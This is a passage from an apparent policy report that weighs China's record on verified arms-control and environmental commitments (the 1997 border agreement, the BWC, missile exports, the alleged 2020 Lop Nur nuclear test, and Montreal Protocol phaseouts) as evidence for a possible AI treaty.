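Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. The NPT requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept these checks, known as safeguards. China is exempt as one of the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, but it has voluntarily accepted safeguards on its civil reactors (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The United States has a similar arrangement. Inspectors see only the facilities China offers, and China may lawfully make weapons in the others. A clean result is therefore weak evidence of how China would treat a limit it had a reason to break.

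China came closest to accepting an inspected limit on its own forces in April 1997, when it signed an agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. The agreement covers a strip 100 kilometres deep on each side of China's border with the four countries. China may keep about 130,000 troops in its strip, and the other four together may keep the same number in theirs. The agreement also caps tanks and other heavy weapons, but it leaves out long-range nuclear weapons. The parties exchange figures and inspect one another's forces.

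No party seems to have publicly accused another of breaking the 1997 agreement, but the parties keep the inspection results to themselves, so outsiders cannot confirm that everyone complied. The limits were probably easy to keep, because China and Russia were settling their border disputes and had no wish to station large armies against each other. The agreement still weakens the claim that China rejects inspected limits on principle. China agreed to them with a neighbour that had a far larger nuclear arsenal, with the same ceiling for both sides.

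By comparison, China and India agreed in 1993 and 1996 to keep their forces along the disputed Himalayan border low, but they set no numerical ceilings and created no inspectorate. In 2020 India accused China of breaking both agreements by massing troops there. China blamed Indian soldiers for crossing the line between the two sides, and at least 24 men died in a clash that June. The two borders differ in more than inspection, since China and India still claim the same land. But without agreed numbers, neither government could show that the other had exceeded a limit.

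### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. Prior notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026) that it has 189 members but no independent inspection body. China is not to blame for that, because the United States rejected an inspection system in 2001 that negotiators had spent years drafting. The United States argued that the system would not catch cheats and would endanger military and commercial secrets.

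Members instead send one another yearly declarations about their laboratories and any past weapons programmes. This is only a political commitment, and in 2024 just over 110 of the 186 members kept it. China has sent a declaration every year since 1989. According to the Arms Control Association, China maintains that it complies with the convention and has never had an active biological weapons programme.

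American officials believe the declarations leave out a great deal. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) assesses that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, and that it "reportedly" made weapons from anthrax, plague and botulinum toxin, among others. China joined the convention in 1984, so if the American dates are right, it broke the ban for several years and has misled the other members ever since. The Soviet Union also kept a programme after joining in 1975, and Moscow admitted it only in 1992. If the American dates for China are wrong, China has no good way to prove it, because nobody has the authority to inspect the sites.

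The State Department is more cautious about present activities. It uses "violation" when it has determined that a country broke a treaty, and "concern" when "factual or legal uncertainty remains". Its concerns about China include work that military medical institutions did in 2024 on toxins and biotechnology with possible weapons uses. The department also "does not have sufficient information to determine" whether China ever destroyed the old programme. The table compares the department's wording for several countries.

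| Country | Biological weapons (report of April 2025) | Chemical weapons (report of April 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | has an offensive programme; "in violation" | certified in non-compliance |
| North Korea | has an offensive programme; "in violation" | not a member |
| Iran | activities "raise concerns" | certified in non-compliance |
| China | activities raise "concerns"; too little information on the old programme | "cannot certify" compliance |

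Newspapers often drop these gradations. The Washington Times (2025) wrote that, according to the report, China's military "is using artificial intelligence" in its toxin research, but the State Department wrote that China "probably is capable" of using publicly available AI tools for such work.

The department is also not neutral. It keeps some of its evidence in secret annexes and finds the United States in compliance with all its own agreements. Chayes and Chayes thought almost all of the department's earlier charges against the Soviet Union were debatable. But the Soviet germ weapons programme turned out to be real, so a charge that outsiders cannot check may still be true.

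China has done little to settle the matter. After several years of meetings about American concerns, its officials failed to appear at a video meeting in 2020, blaming technical problems (The Washington Times, 2021). They refused again the following year (The Washington Times, April 2022). Skipping a meeting matters more under the BWC than it would under a treaty with inspectors, because such meetings are one of the few ways that another government can ask questions and get an answer.

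### Missiles for Pakistan

The best evidence for McGuire's verdict comes from China's exports. In 1979 China's State Council told its ministries to sell surplus goods abroad because the government lacked money for modernisation. From 1981 China exported nuclear materials without IAEA safeguards. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 1983 American intelligence estimate, which judged that China did so "mainly to earn hard currency". During the 1980s and 1990s China helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and sold missiles to Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran.

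Western governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, a voluntary arrangement to restrict exports of missiles that can carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometres. It has no system for checking compliance. China was not a member. In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese state companies for supplying Pakistan with technology for the M-11, a mobile missile whose range fell just short of 300 kilometres with its standard warhead. That November, China said it would observe the MTCR's guidelines if the sanctions ended. It confirmed this in writing in February 1992, and Washington lifted the sanctions in March.

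Before the end of the year, American intelligence agencies had reports of new M-11 shipments to Pakistan. The Clinton administration imposed sanctions again in August 1993. It accused China of sending equipment for the M-11 but did not claim to have proved that it delivered whole missiles, which would have required harsher penalties. China denied breaking its promise. In October 1994 it made a more precise one, not to export any ground-to-ground missile "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The new wording mattered because an M-11 with a lighter warhead could fly further than its advertised range. The United States lifted the sanctions again.

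In November 2000 the United States concluded that Chinese organisations were still helping missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran. It waived the sanctions in return for a third promise from China, which agreed not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons and to publish a list of controlled exports. Less than a year later, the United States penalised another Chinese state company over shipments to Pakistan. China published its missile export rules in August 2002.

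The United States accused Chinese organisations of new transfers after each of three promises. China's defenders can point out that the first promise was conditional and loosely worded. They can also cite the American sale of 150 fighter aircraft to Taiwan, which President George H. W. Bush announced in September 1992. Beijing considered the sale a breach of a 1982 American promise to reduce arms sales to the island, and some scholars think the M-11 shipments were retaliation. If they are right, China treated its own promise as one side of a bargain that Washington had already broken. That would somewhat reassure a government that intended to keep its side of an AI treaty, unless China could decide for itself that an unrelated dispute had released it from the treaty.

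### Reactors and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

China kept its nuclear export promises better than its missile ones. In 1996, after the United States learned that a Chinese state company had sold Pakistan magnets for uranium centrifuges, China pledged not to assist nuclear facilities without safeguards. It tightened its nuclear export policy the next year. In return, Washington could offer to bring into effect a nuclear cooperation agreement that the two countries had signed in 1985. Congress had blocked the agreement until the president certified that China met certain conditions on nonproliferation. President Clinton told Congress in January 1998 that China had made "substantial strides".

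In 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members promise not to build reactors in a country that keeps any of its nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards. Pakistan has several such facilities. China had contracts for two reactors at Chashma in Pakistan before it joined, and nobody disputes that it could finish those. But the site now has five Chinese reactor projects, and the United States argues that the last three are inconsistent with China's commitments. China replies that an older agreement with Pakistan covers the later reactors and that the IAEA inspects them.

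The American argument looks stronger on the text, since an exception for old agreements that allows new reactors indefinitely would leave little of the rule. But the group's guidelines are not legally binding, and in 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt a friendly country, India, which also has nuclear weapons and facilities outside safeguards. Unlike China, the United States obtained permission first, but neither country let the guidelines stop a sale it considered important. China did not try to hide the reactors, so better verification would not have changed the outcome.

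### Why exports fell, and what continues

The political scientist Evan Medeiros studied two decades of Chinese export policy in his 2007 book *Reluctant Restraint*. He credits much of the change to American diplomacy, which combined sanctions with rewards such as nuclear cooperation. Chinese officials also came to see the spread of nuclear weapons as a danger to China, and the government developed a community of arms control specialists. Progress was slower on missiles. No treaty banned their export, Chinese officials saw the MTCR as a club whose members had written the rules without China, and they resented American objections to their missile sales while the United States was arming Taiwan. Gallagher similarly finds China constructive in cooperative efforts against proliferation and critical of coercive ones.

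American officials now accept that the Chinese government is no longer directly involved in nuclear proliferation or transfers of complete missile systems, but they complain about companies and individuals in China. Chinese suppliers are the main source of various kinds of equipment and technology for Iran's missile programme, according to an April 2026 State Department report cited by the Congressional Research Service. Between June 2023 and May 2025, the United States repeatedly penalised Chinese suppliers to the missile programmes of Iran and Pakistan.

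The State Department's main compliance report had a section on Chinese missile exports in 2023 (U.S. State Department, 2023), but the 2024 and 2025 editions do not address them. The 2025 edition does mention continuing concern about China's nuclear test moratorium. The omission of missile exports does not clear China, since a separate State Department report continued to accuse Chinese firms in both years.

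How much these exports count against Beijing depends on whether it could stop them. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, told Politico in 2017 that China had not devoted the "priority, effort, or resources" to the problem, and that after more than 20 years this "becomes a choice". Policing exporters is hard even for a rich and determined government, as the smuggling of American AI chips into China shows. But in 2022 the United States asked China to investigate a number of specific cases, and most remained unresolved. Weak administration can explain why Beijing did not find the exporters itself, but it is a poor explanation for why so little happened after Washington identified them.

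## Seismic and satellite evidence: the nuclear test moratorium

China carried out 45 known nuclear tests, the last in July 1996. On 29 July it announced a moratorium starting the next day, and in September it became one of the first countries to sign the CTBT. China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion article in the state press, presents the thirty years since then as a sign of China's reliability. The United States claims that China broke the moratorium on 22 June 2020. Outsiders can partly check both claims using seismometers in other countries.

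### What China promised and what it gave up

The CTBT enters into force only when 44 listed countries with nuclear technology have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, the United States, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia has revoked its ratification. For now, a signatory's main legal duty comes from Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which forbids a state to defeat the purpose of a treaty it has signed unless it makes clear that it no longer intends to join. Since the purpose of the CTBT is to end nuclear explosions, a secret test would probably violate this duty as well as the moratorium. But Article 18 does not oblige a signatory to admit inspectors.

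China gave up more than the United States did by stopping nuclear tests. Weapons scientists now rely on computer models, which they calibrate with data from old explosions. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a study by the German foreign policy institute SWP, counts 1,054 American tests and 715 Soviet ones. China conducted one test for every 23 American ones and recorded them with poorer instruments. SWP reports that experts largely agree China would gain the most if every country resumed testing. The moratorium is therefore a fairly deep commitment, in the sense Downs and colleagues use.

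The moratorium probably restricted China less in 1996 than it does now. According to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, 11 of China's 45 tests took place between 1990 and 1996 and helped to develop warheads for three types of missile. China seems to have finished the weapons it then wanted before it gave up testing. PISM thinks China can enlarge its arsenal without further explosions by using those designs, stolen American documents and supercomputers. Without tests, however, China would have more trouble proving new kinds of warhead, such as very compact ones for hypersonic missiles or low-yield ones for a regional war, so it has more reason to cheat now than when it stopped testing.

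### Thirty years without a large test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna already runs a monitoring network of more than 300 stations. They measure tremors in the ground and sound waves in the sea and air, and sample the air for radioactive material. The network can detect a nuclear explosion equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT, which is about one-thirtieth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

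China's earlier tests were easy to detect. RCTWG (2026), a tsunami research group in California, notes that the documented tests of 1990 to 1996 at Lop Nur, China's test site in Xinjiang, had seismic magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5. The 2020 event that the United States alleges was a test had a magnitude of 2.75. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, so even the smallest of the earlier tests shook the ground roughly 140 times as hard as the 2020 event.

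Since 1996, no monitoring agency has reported an explosion at Lop Nur comparable to China's earlier tests there, and the American allegations concern much smaller explosions. This is strong evidence that China has stopped large tests, because they can be detected without Beijing's cooperation. PISM reports that in 2020 the US State Department accused China of blocking the CTBTO's access to seismic sensors on Chinese territory. That reflects badly on China's transparency, but stations in neighbouring countries would still have recorded a large explosion.

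The evidence shows less about China's motives, because Beijing knew that others would detect a large test. It also knew that the American moratorium allows the United States to resume testing if another state tests. China may have kept its promise partly because breaking it would have freed the United States to test.

### Why "zero yield" is hard to police

The CTBT bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define a nuclear explosion. Under the "zero-yield" standard, a state may not set off a self-sustaining chain reaction, in which each splitting atom triggers at least one more, however little energy it releases. A state may still conduct "subcritical" experiments, which blow up plutonium with ordinary explosives but use too little of it, or compress it too weakly, to sustain a reaction. The United States has conducted 34 of them since 1992. According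 to SWP, one such experiment releases nuclear energy equivalent to about 0.1 milligrams of TNT.

American officials have accused both Russia and China of crossing this line with "hydronuclear" tests, in which the chain reaction sustains itself only briefly. The plutonium in such a test may release less energy than the ordinary explosives around it. No distant seismometer could distinguish the test from a permitted experiment, and the CTBTO's global network would probably not detect either one.

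It is also unclear how firmly the five recognised nuclear powers have agreed on the standard. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, call the standard more a political distinction than a technical one, because the negotiators left the term undefined. However, Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state for arms control and a harsh critic of the treaty, acknowledged in October 2026 that all five powers had accepted the standard during the negotiations. The disagreement is therefore more about whether anyone can check compliance than about what the governments meant.

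Better instruments might help, but they would have to be near the test site, which would require the consent of the country under suspicion. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) proposes measuring the radiation from debris in the steel vessel that held the experiment, which could show whether the reaction had sustained itself. *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (2026) suggests watching for neutrinos, particles that a nuclear explosion releases in a burst and that can pass through rock. A detector close to a chemical explosion could set an upper limit on any nuclear energy the explosion released.

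### The signal of 22 June 2020

In 2019 the State Department said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018, but did not accuse it of breaking the test ban. On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said the Chinese military had hidden its tests because it knew that they violated China's commitments.

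Eleven days later Yeaw said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, part of the CTBTO's network, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. It came from Lop Nur, about 720 kilometres away. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, Yeaw says there is "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". Less than a week later in Geneva, he called it a "probable explosion", according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026). The United States estimates its yield at 10 tons if nothing muffled it.

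The CTBTO said on the day of DiNanno's speech that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. After Yeaw's talk, the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the level at which it can identify a test. He said the cause could not be determined from those data alone. The two statements are compatible, since a network can record a tremor without providing enough data to identify its cause.

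*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, also found a signal at 9:18 from the Lop Nur region. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so it tends to produce strong compression waves. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, which usually produces stronger shear waves that move the ground from side to side. The 2020 signal had strong compression waves, but NORSAR warned that a natural earthquake can produce a similar signal, particularly when the data come mostly from one good station. NORSAR also said that it could not locate the source precisely and that it "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation.

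In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, the seismologist Ivan Kitov (2026) looked for events that the CTBTO might have missed. He finds that the organisation's catalogue for the wider region is complete only down to about magnitude 4, so it misses many smaller events. He compared the recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020 with the wave patterns of past events, a method that can reveal much weaker signals. This produced 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most came during working hours, which suggests mining, and they clustered mainly in places already known for earthquakes or industry. No analyst had reviewed the candidates, so they do not settle what happened at Lop Nur, but they do show that a small tremor in this part of China is not unusual.

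Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared satellite photographs of the northern tunnel area at Lop Nur from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. A test could still have taken place elsewhere on the large site, or in one of those tunnels without leaving a trace on the surface. Other satellite images show that China has added roads, tunnels and explosives storage at Lop Nur since 2020. But construction is also visible at the American and Russian test sites, and the new tunnels could be used for permitted experiments as well as forbidden tests.

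China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before he accused China. The American government therefore had a motive to find a Chinese test, and China would have had an equally strong motive to deny one, so neither the accusation nor the denial is much evidence.

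PISM notes that members of Congress with access to secret intelligence have not disputed the earlier American assessments, and takes this as a sign that the evidence is good. It may be, but PISM also notes that the CIA mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test in 1997. Yeaw declined to answer when asked whether the United States had any evidence beyond the seismic readings.

### How much a cavity can hide

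The American case depends heavily on decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large cavity instead of packing it tightly in rock. The gas expands into the empty space and pushes less hard on the walls, so less of the energy leaves as seismic waves. A 2012 report from the US National Academies of Sciences found that the largest recorded reduction in apparent yield was a factor of 70, in salt. It predicted a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock. Kitov gives a factor of only 5 to 10 for long, narrow cavities such as tunnels, based on chemical explosions.

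A 300-ton explosion in hard rock would therefore look like one of 7.5 tons (300 / 40) to 15 tons (300 / 20). The last column of the table shows the actual size of an explosion that would look like 10 tons, the American estimate.

| Where the explosion happens | Muffling factor | What a 300-ton explosion looks like | What a 10-ton signal could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed in rock | 1 | 300 tons | 10 tons |
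| Tunnel | 5–10 | 30–60 tons | 50–100 tons |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20–40 | 7.5–15 tons | 200–400 tons |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | about 4 tons | 700 tons |

All the apparent yields, including that of the unmuffled 300-ton explosion, are below the CTBTO's detection threshold of about 500 tons for its network as a whole. But two researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cited by Liang, wrote in 2020 that the network might be able to use recordings of past tests at known sites to detect new explosions there as small as a few tons. China would need a cavity mainly to hide a test from this more sensitive monitoring and from the separate American system.

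Sources disagree about the geology of Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez write that the site is built into a salt lake and suits decoupling, while Liang reports that China's tests there took place in granite and other rock. They may be describing different parts of a very large site. A salt lake on the surface also doesn't prove that the thick, deep layers of salt needed for decoupling lie beneath it.

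Kitov also warns that vaporised material can seep to the surface through cracks in hard rock and reveal an explosion that no seismometer detected, whereas thick salt can seal it in. He estimates that hiding one kiloton takes a cavity about 40 metres across. If the necessary volume grows in proportion to the yield, 300 tons would need a cavity about 27 metres across, with the volume of four Olympic swimming pools. Digging this out of granite would be slow but possible, and the workers could perhaps pass off the rubble as waste from ordinary tunnelling. A 10-kiloton test would need a cavity 86 metres across, so decoupling is much more plausible for small tests than for large ones.

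SWP's study, published in August 2026, argues that the signal was probably a nuclear test, though it concedes the evidence is inconclusive. It interprets the two events as an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity. That is possible, but the CTBTO has not said so, and Yeaw himself described a single explosion. SWP also argues that 200 to 400 tons would be too large for a permitted chemical explosion. This is circular, because those figures assume a cavity. Without a cavity, the signal matches an explosion of roughly 10 tons, and governments do set off chemical explosions of that size at test sites.

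### What a small test would be worth

If the event was a nuclear test, its size would affect what China learned from it. The National Academies report found that explosions below 100 tons could help with safety tests and with simple low-yield weapons. Between 100 tons and one kiloton, a country could improve its warhead designs and confirm that compact ones work. It would learn much less from a hydronuclear test.

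A test could also have produced a nuclear yield by accident. In December 1957 an American safety experiment called Coulomb-C produced an unexpected yield of 500 tons and forced people to evacuate part of the Nevada site. Rodgers and Bermudez give four explanations for the alleged Chinese test: an accident, safety work, new designs, and practice in recognising other countries' hidden tests. Unlike an accident, a deliberate explosion in a cavity dug to hide it would be strong evidence of bad faith, and the clearest known case of China secretly breaking one of its own arms control promises. The public data cannot distinguish between these possibilities or show that there was a nuclear explosion.

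By contrast, the illicit CFC-11 emissions went on for years, and the gas stays in the atmosphere for decades, so scientists could measure it repeatedly. A small explosion produces a faint signal that they have only one chance to record.

### Talks, sensors and an experiment in Nevada

In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had been confronting China in confidential talks over the alleged tests. Kommersant's Russian summary of the report, *WSJ*, says they met on the sidelines of conferences in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. The Americans urged China to respond to the accusation and proposed new monitoring, including radiation sensors and seismic instruments, but China still denied having tested.

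In October, one of the sources in CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* said that the Chinese had first raised the idea of visiting each other's nuclear facilities, and that Washington would be open to including test sites. Senior Chinese officials denied proposing the visits, according to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). China had earlier turned down the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to the Nevada test site.

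China's usual reason for secrecy, that its missiles must survive an attack, hardly applies to a test tunnel. China might still fear that sensors would reveal something about its warheads, and the United States might have the same worry about sensors in Nevada. But accepting sensors at Lop Nur would be much better evidence of China's good faith than another denial. The sensors could not establish what happened in 2020, though they would make later tests riskier.

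The United States is also trying to improve detection from a distance. On 30 September 2026 it set off 16 tons of chemical explosive in a tunnel in Nevada, the second in a series of experiments designed to imitate the alleged Chinese test. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the explosion also released radioactive tracers and that scientists will use the data to check their models of decoupled explosions. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that similar experiments between 2021 and 2023 may explain why American officials became more certain about a signal from 2020. If so, publishing the results would let independent seismologists test the accusation.

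### Inspections that cannot start

The CTBT provides for on-site inspections in this kind of dispute. Any member could request an inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres, and it would go ahead if at least 30 of the 51 states on the treaty's Executive Council approved. Neither the accuser nor the accused would have a veto, unlike under the MIRI draft. Inspectors could look for disturbed ground, take samples and search for radioactive gas. But inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, and seven other countries would still need to ratify it even if China and the United States both did.

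In October 2026 the American mission to the UN called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". The treaty's present monitoring cannot detect tests all the way down to zero yield. Inspections would narrow this gap but not close it, because a country could remove the vessel used to contain a very small test before inspectors arrived, and most of the radioactive gas decays within weeks or months. Yet by not ratifying the treaty, the United States and China both help to prevent inspections that could test the American accusation against China and could clear China of it.

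As another option if the United States insists on matching its rivals' tests, Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that the nuclear powers could permit very small explosions, perhaps below 500 tons, and monitor them openly. The rule would then forbid only explosions that instruments can detect, much as the MIRI draft permits the smallest training runs. The change would benefit China because explosions between 100 and 500 tons are large enough to help validate compact warhead designs, and China, which has conducted only 45 tests, has the most to learn from them.

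## Payment and audit records: the Multilateral Fund and China's phaseouts

China refused nuclear limits partly because it thought the terms favoured countries that had already built what they wanted. It objected on similar grounds to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on gases that destroy the ozone layer, but joined after other governments changed the terms. It then closed its factories that made the most harmful of these gases, and other governments paid much of the cost in instalments that depended on outside checks.

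### Why China waited until 1991

The ozone layer shields people from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and insulating foam, and halons, used in fire extinguishers, destroy ozone. The Montreal Protocol gives developing countries more time to give up these substances if they use less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. Industrialised countries phased out the main halons in 1994 and CFCs in 1996, but developing countries had until 2010. China's first binding limit on CFCs was a freeze in 1999 at its average level from 1995 to 1997.

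The extra time was not enough to persuade China to join. Zhao and Ortolano (2003), in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, draw largely on interviews with Chinese officials to describe a dispute between ministries. The chemical industry ministry feared that imported substitutes would ruin factories that had just opened. The State Planning Commission thought China had neither the money nor the technology to replace CFCs. But the light industry ministry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join because the Protocol bans trade with non-members in the listed substances, in products that contain them and in products made with them. If China stayed out, its refrigerator makers would lose many foreign customers. Kelly (2004), in *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, calls the Protocol one of the first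 environmental agreements to use trade sanctions in this way.

The ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the Protocol guaranteed financial and technical help. In 1989 Chinese delegates proposed an international fund. China and India argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should bear most of the cost. Both had bargaining power because their growing industries could have offset much of other countries' cuts. The parties created the Multilateral Fund in London in June 1990, and China ratified the amended treaty a year later.

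The trade restrictions were already in the 1987 text, so they alone had not been enough to bring China in. But they had had little time to hurt China, because the Protocol took effect only in 1989. The sequence is better evidence about China's sincerity, because China had named a condition and joined once other governments met it. Other governments have never tested China's stated objections to nuclear limits this way. Governments that want China to accept burdensome AI limits might therefore learn more by improving their offer than by debating China's motives for refusing.

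### How the Fund pays

Donor governments replenish the Fund every three years. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (1999), seven donor countries and seven recipients sit on its Executive Committee, so neither group has a majority.

The Fund pays only "incremental" costs, meaning the extra cost of providing the same service without the old substances. If a foam manufacturer would spend $2 million on equipment and chemicals using CFCs but $2.6 million using a substitute, the Fund pays the $600,000 difference and the manufacturer pays the rest.

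At first the Fund paid for one factory conversion at a time. In 1995 it introduced sector plans, which cover a whole industry. The committee agrees to pay a plan's total incremental cost and releases the money year by year if the country meets its targets.

The Multilateral Fund's *Updated Agreement Between the Government of China and the Executive Committee* limits China's total use of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) in each year from 2013 to 2015, with separate ceilings for five industries. HCFCs replaced CFCs in many products and do less damage to ozone. The limits are in ozone depletion potential (ODP) tonnes. One ODP tonne is the amount of a gas that destroys as much ozone as a tonne of CFC-11.

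Before each payment, the World Bank checks whether China met the national ceilings for every year with a report due. In industries where factories are switching to other chemicals, inspectors also visit a random sample of the production lines that finished converting that year. The sample must include at least 5 percent of the lines and account for at least 10 percent of the HCFC use that the industry phased out. China must also show that it enforces a system of licences and quotas, that earlier projects have made real progress, and that it has spent more than a fifth of the previous payment.

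If China exceeds a ceiling, it loses its right to the next payment until it has met the obligations that were due. The committee may also deduct a set amount for each ODP kilogram over the ceiling. At a hypothetical rate of $100 a kilogram, an excess of 100 ODP tonnes would cost China $10 million. These penalties are tougher than the WTO's, where a government that ends a violation on time pays nothing for the years it lasted. But the committee has discretion in each case, and once it has decided, the breach no longer delays later payments.

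The World Bank verified the national totals independently of the Chinese government, but it was also running the $73 million foam plan, for which the Fund paid it another $5.3 million in support costs. It therefore had some interest in reporting that the programme was working.

### Failure and recovery in the 1990s

China had promised the Fund voluntary cuts by 1996, but that year its production of ozone-depleting substances was 94 percent above target and its consumption 65 percent above. By then it was the world's largest producer and consumer of these substances, partly because rich countries had stopped and partly because its economy was growing fast.

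Zhao and Ortolano mostly blame weak administration. The national environment agency had little experience managing projects, and it shut out the local environmental bureaus that normally enforced its rules. Some bureaus suspected the agency wanted to keep control of the Fund's money. The agency's regulations were vague, rarely specified penalties and mostly exempted existing factories. Industrial ministries supplied late and inaccurate figures, and had a reason to overstate consumption because a larger total could bring in more money. More than 1,000 small foam manufacturers received nothing from the Fund, and many did not know that the Fund or the limits on CFCs existed.

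In 1997 the agency put the local bureaus in charge of collecting data and enforcing the rules. The bureaus inspected factories to check what the owners reported, and the agency could compare the bureaus' figures with those from the ministries. The following year it began using quotas and auctions. CFC producers received quotas that shrank each year, which they could sell to one another. Halon producers offered to close production lines at a price per kilogram, and the agency accepted the cheapest offers until that year's money from the Fund ran out.

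The results improved quickly. In 1999, three years before the freeze on halons took effect, China's production and consumption of them were both about 44 percent below the 1995–97 average. Its CFC consumption was about 17 percent below the limit, though its CFC production was only slightly below. Chayes and Chayes would expect this pattern, because compliance improved when the government got more staff, better data and more money.

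The recovery was a little less impressive than it looks. The freeze was based on average output from 1995 to 1997, and China overshot its own targets in the middle of that period, which raised its limit. If ministries also overstated their consumption in those years, the limit would have been higher still. Nothing suggests that Beijing planned this, but a country that expects a freeze based on its recent output has a reason to keep that output high.

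In March 1999 the Fund and China agreed on a plan to end CFC production in stages. The money passed through a World Bank project that also covered halons and two solvents. The World Bank's *CN ODS IV PHASE OUT PRJ* lists $350 million committed to the whole project. According to a 2007 announcement republished by the Brazilian environmental group Pick-upau, 31 CFC and halon factories had already shut. The World Bank (2013) reports that China closed its CFC and halon production capacity nearly three years ahead of schedule.

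Auditors could check closures most easily where few organisations were involved. The cigarette industry, which was under a state monopoly, used CFC-11 to puff up shredded tobacco. The committee approved the tobacco plan in March 2000, and each year's payment depended on the previous year's target, according to UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency. UNIDO's *Project Completion Report for Tobacco Sector Plan for CFC-11 Phase-out In China* includes a schedule for dismantling 73 production lines in 58 factories, few enough for an inspector to visit and see whether the machines are still there. Foam manufacturers were far more numerous, and many were small.

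### The HCFC agreement in numbers

The table sets out the agreement on HCFC use. The results come from the World Bank's *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II* (2018).

| Year | Protocol limit (ODP tonnes) | Agreed ceiling (ODP tonnes) | Verified result | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | none | none | not applicable | $127.0m |
| 2012 | none | none | not applicable | $32.9m |
| 2013 | 19,269 | 18,865 | Protocol freeze met | $37.8m |
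| 2014 | 19,269 | 18,865 | no separate result given | $32.4m |
| 2015 | 17,342 | 16,979 | agreed ceiling met | $39.9m |
| Whole agreement | | 3,386 to be phased out | | $270.0m, or about $80,000 per ODP tonne |

China accepted ceilings about 2 percent below what the Protocol required. Polyurethane foam makers had to reduce their use by 17 percent between 2013 and 2015, while most of the other industries had to cut theirs by 10 percent.

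The cost per tonne depends on how one counts the tonnes. HCFCs deplete much less ozone per tonne than CFC-11, so 3,386 ODP tonnes is roughly 45,500 tonnes of gas, and the Fund paid about $6 per kilogram. But the national ceiling fell by only 1,887 ODP tonnes, presumably because some conversions offset growth elsewhere. Measured against that fall, the Fund paid about $143,000 per ODP tonne.

Less of the money depended on meeting the ceilings than the rules suggest. Nearly half was due in 2011, two years before the first ceiling. The committee considered later payments at its last meeting of each year, before that year's data were due, so the payment for 2014 was the first that China could lose by missing a ceiling. Only the last two payments, $72 million or 27 percent of the total, depended on a verified result, and none depended on the 2015 result. Paying early makes sense because factories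 need the money before they can change their equipment. China still had a reason to meet the last ceiling, because it hoped for money for later stages.

### Production, HFCs and the next round of money

Under a separate agreement in 2013, the Fund offered China up to $385 million to end HCFC production by 2030, according to UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*. UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) gives $380 million. The first stage was worth $95 million, which, added to the $270 million for reducing use, brought the Fund's support for China's first round of HCFC cuts to $365 million.

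Some of this money was for retiring idle plants. Closing an idle plant does not reduce output immediately, but it prevents the owner from restarting production when prices rise. China also had to ensure that subsidised plants did not switch to making HCFCs as raw material for other chemicals, a use the Protocol does not restrict. According to World Bank checks, China met the 10 percent cut in HCFC production that the Protocol required by 1 January 2015.

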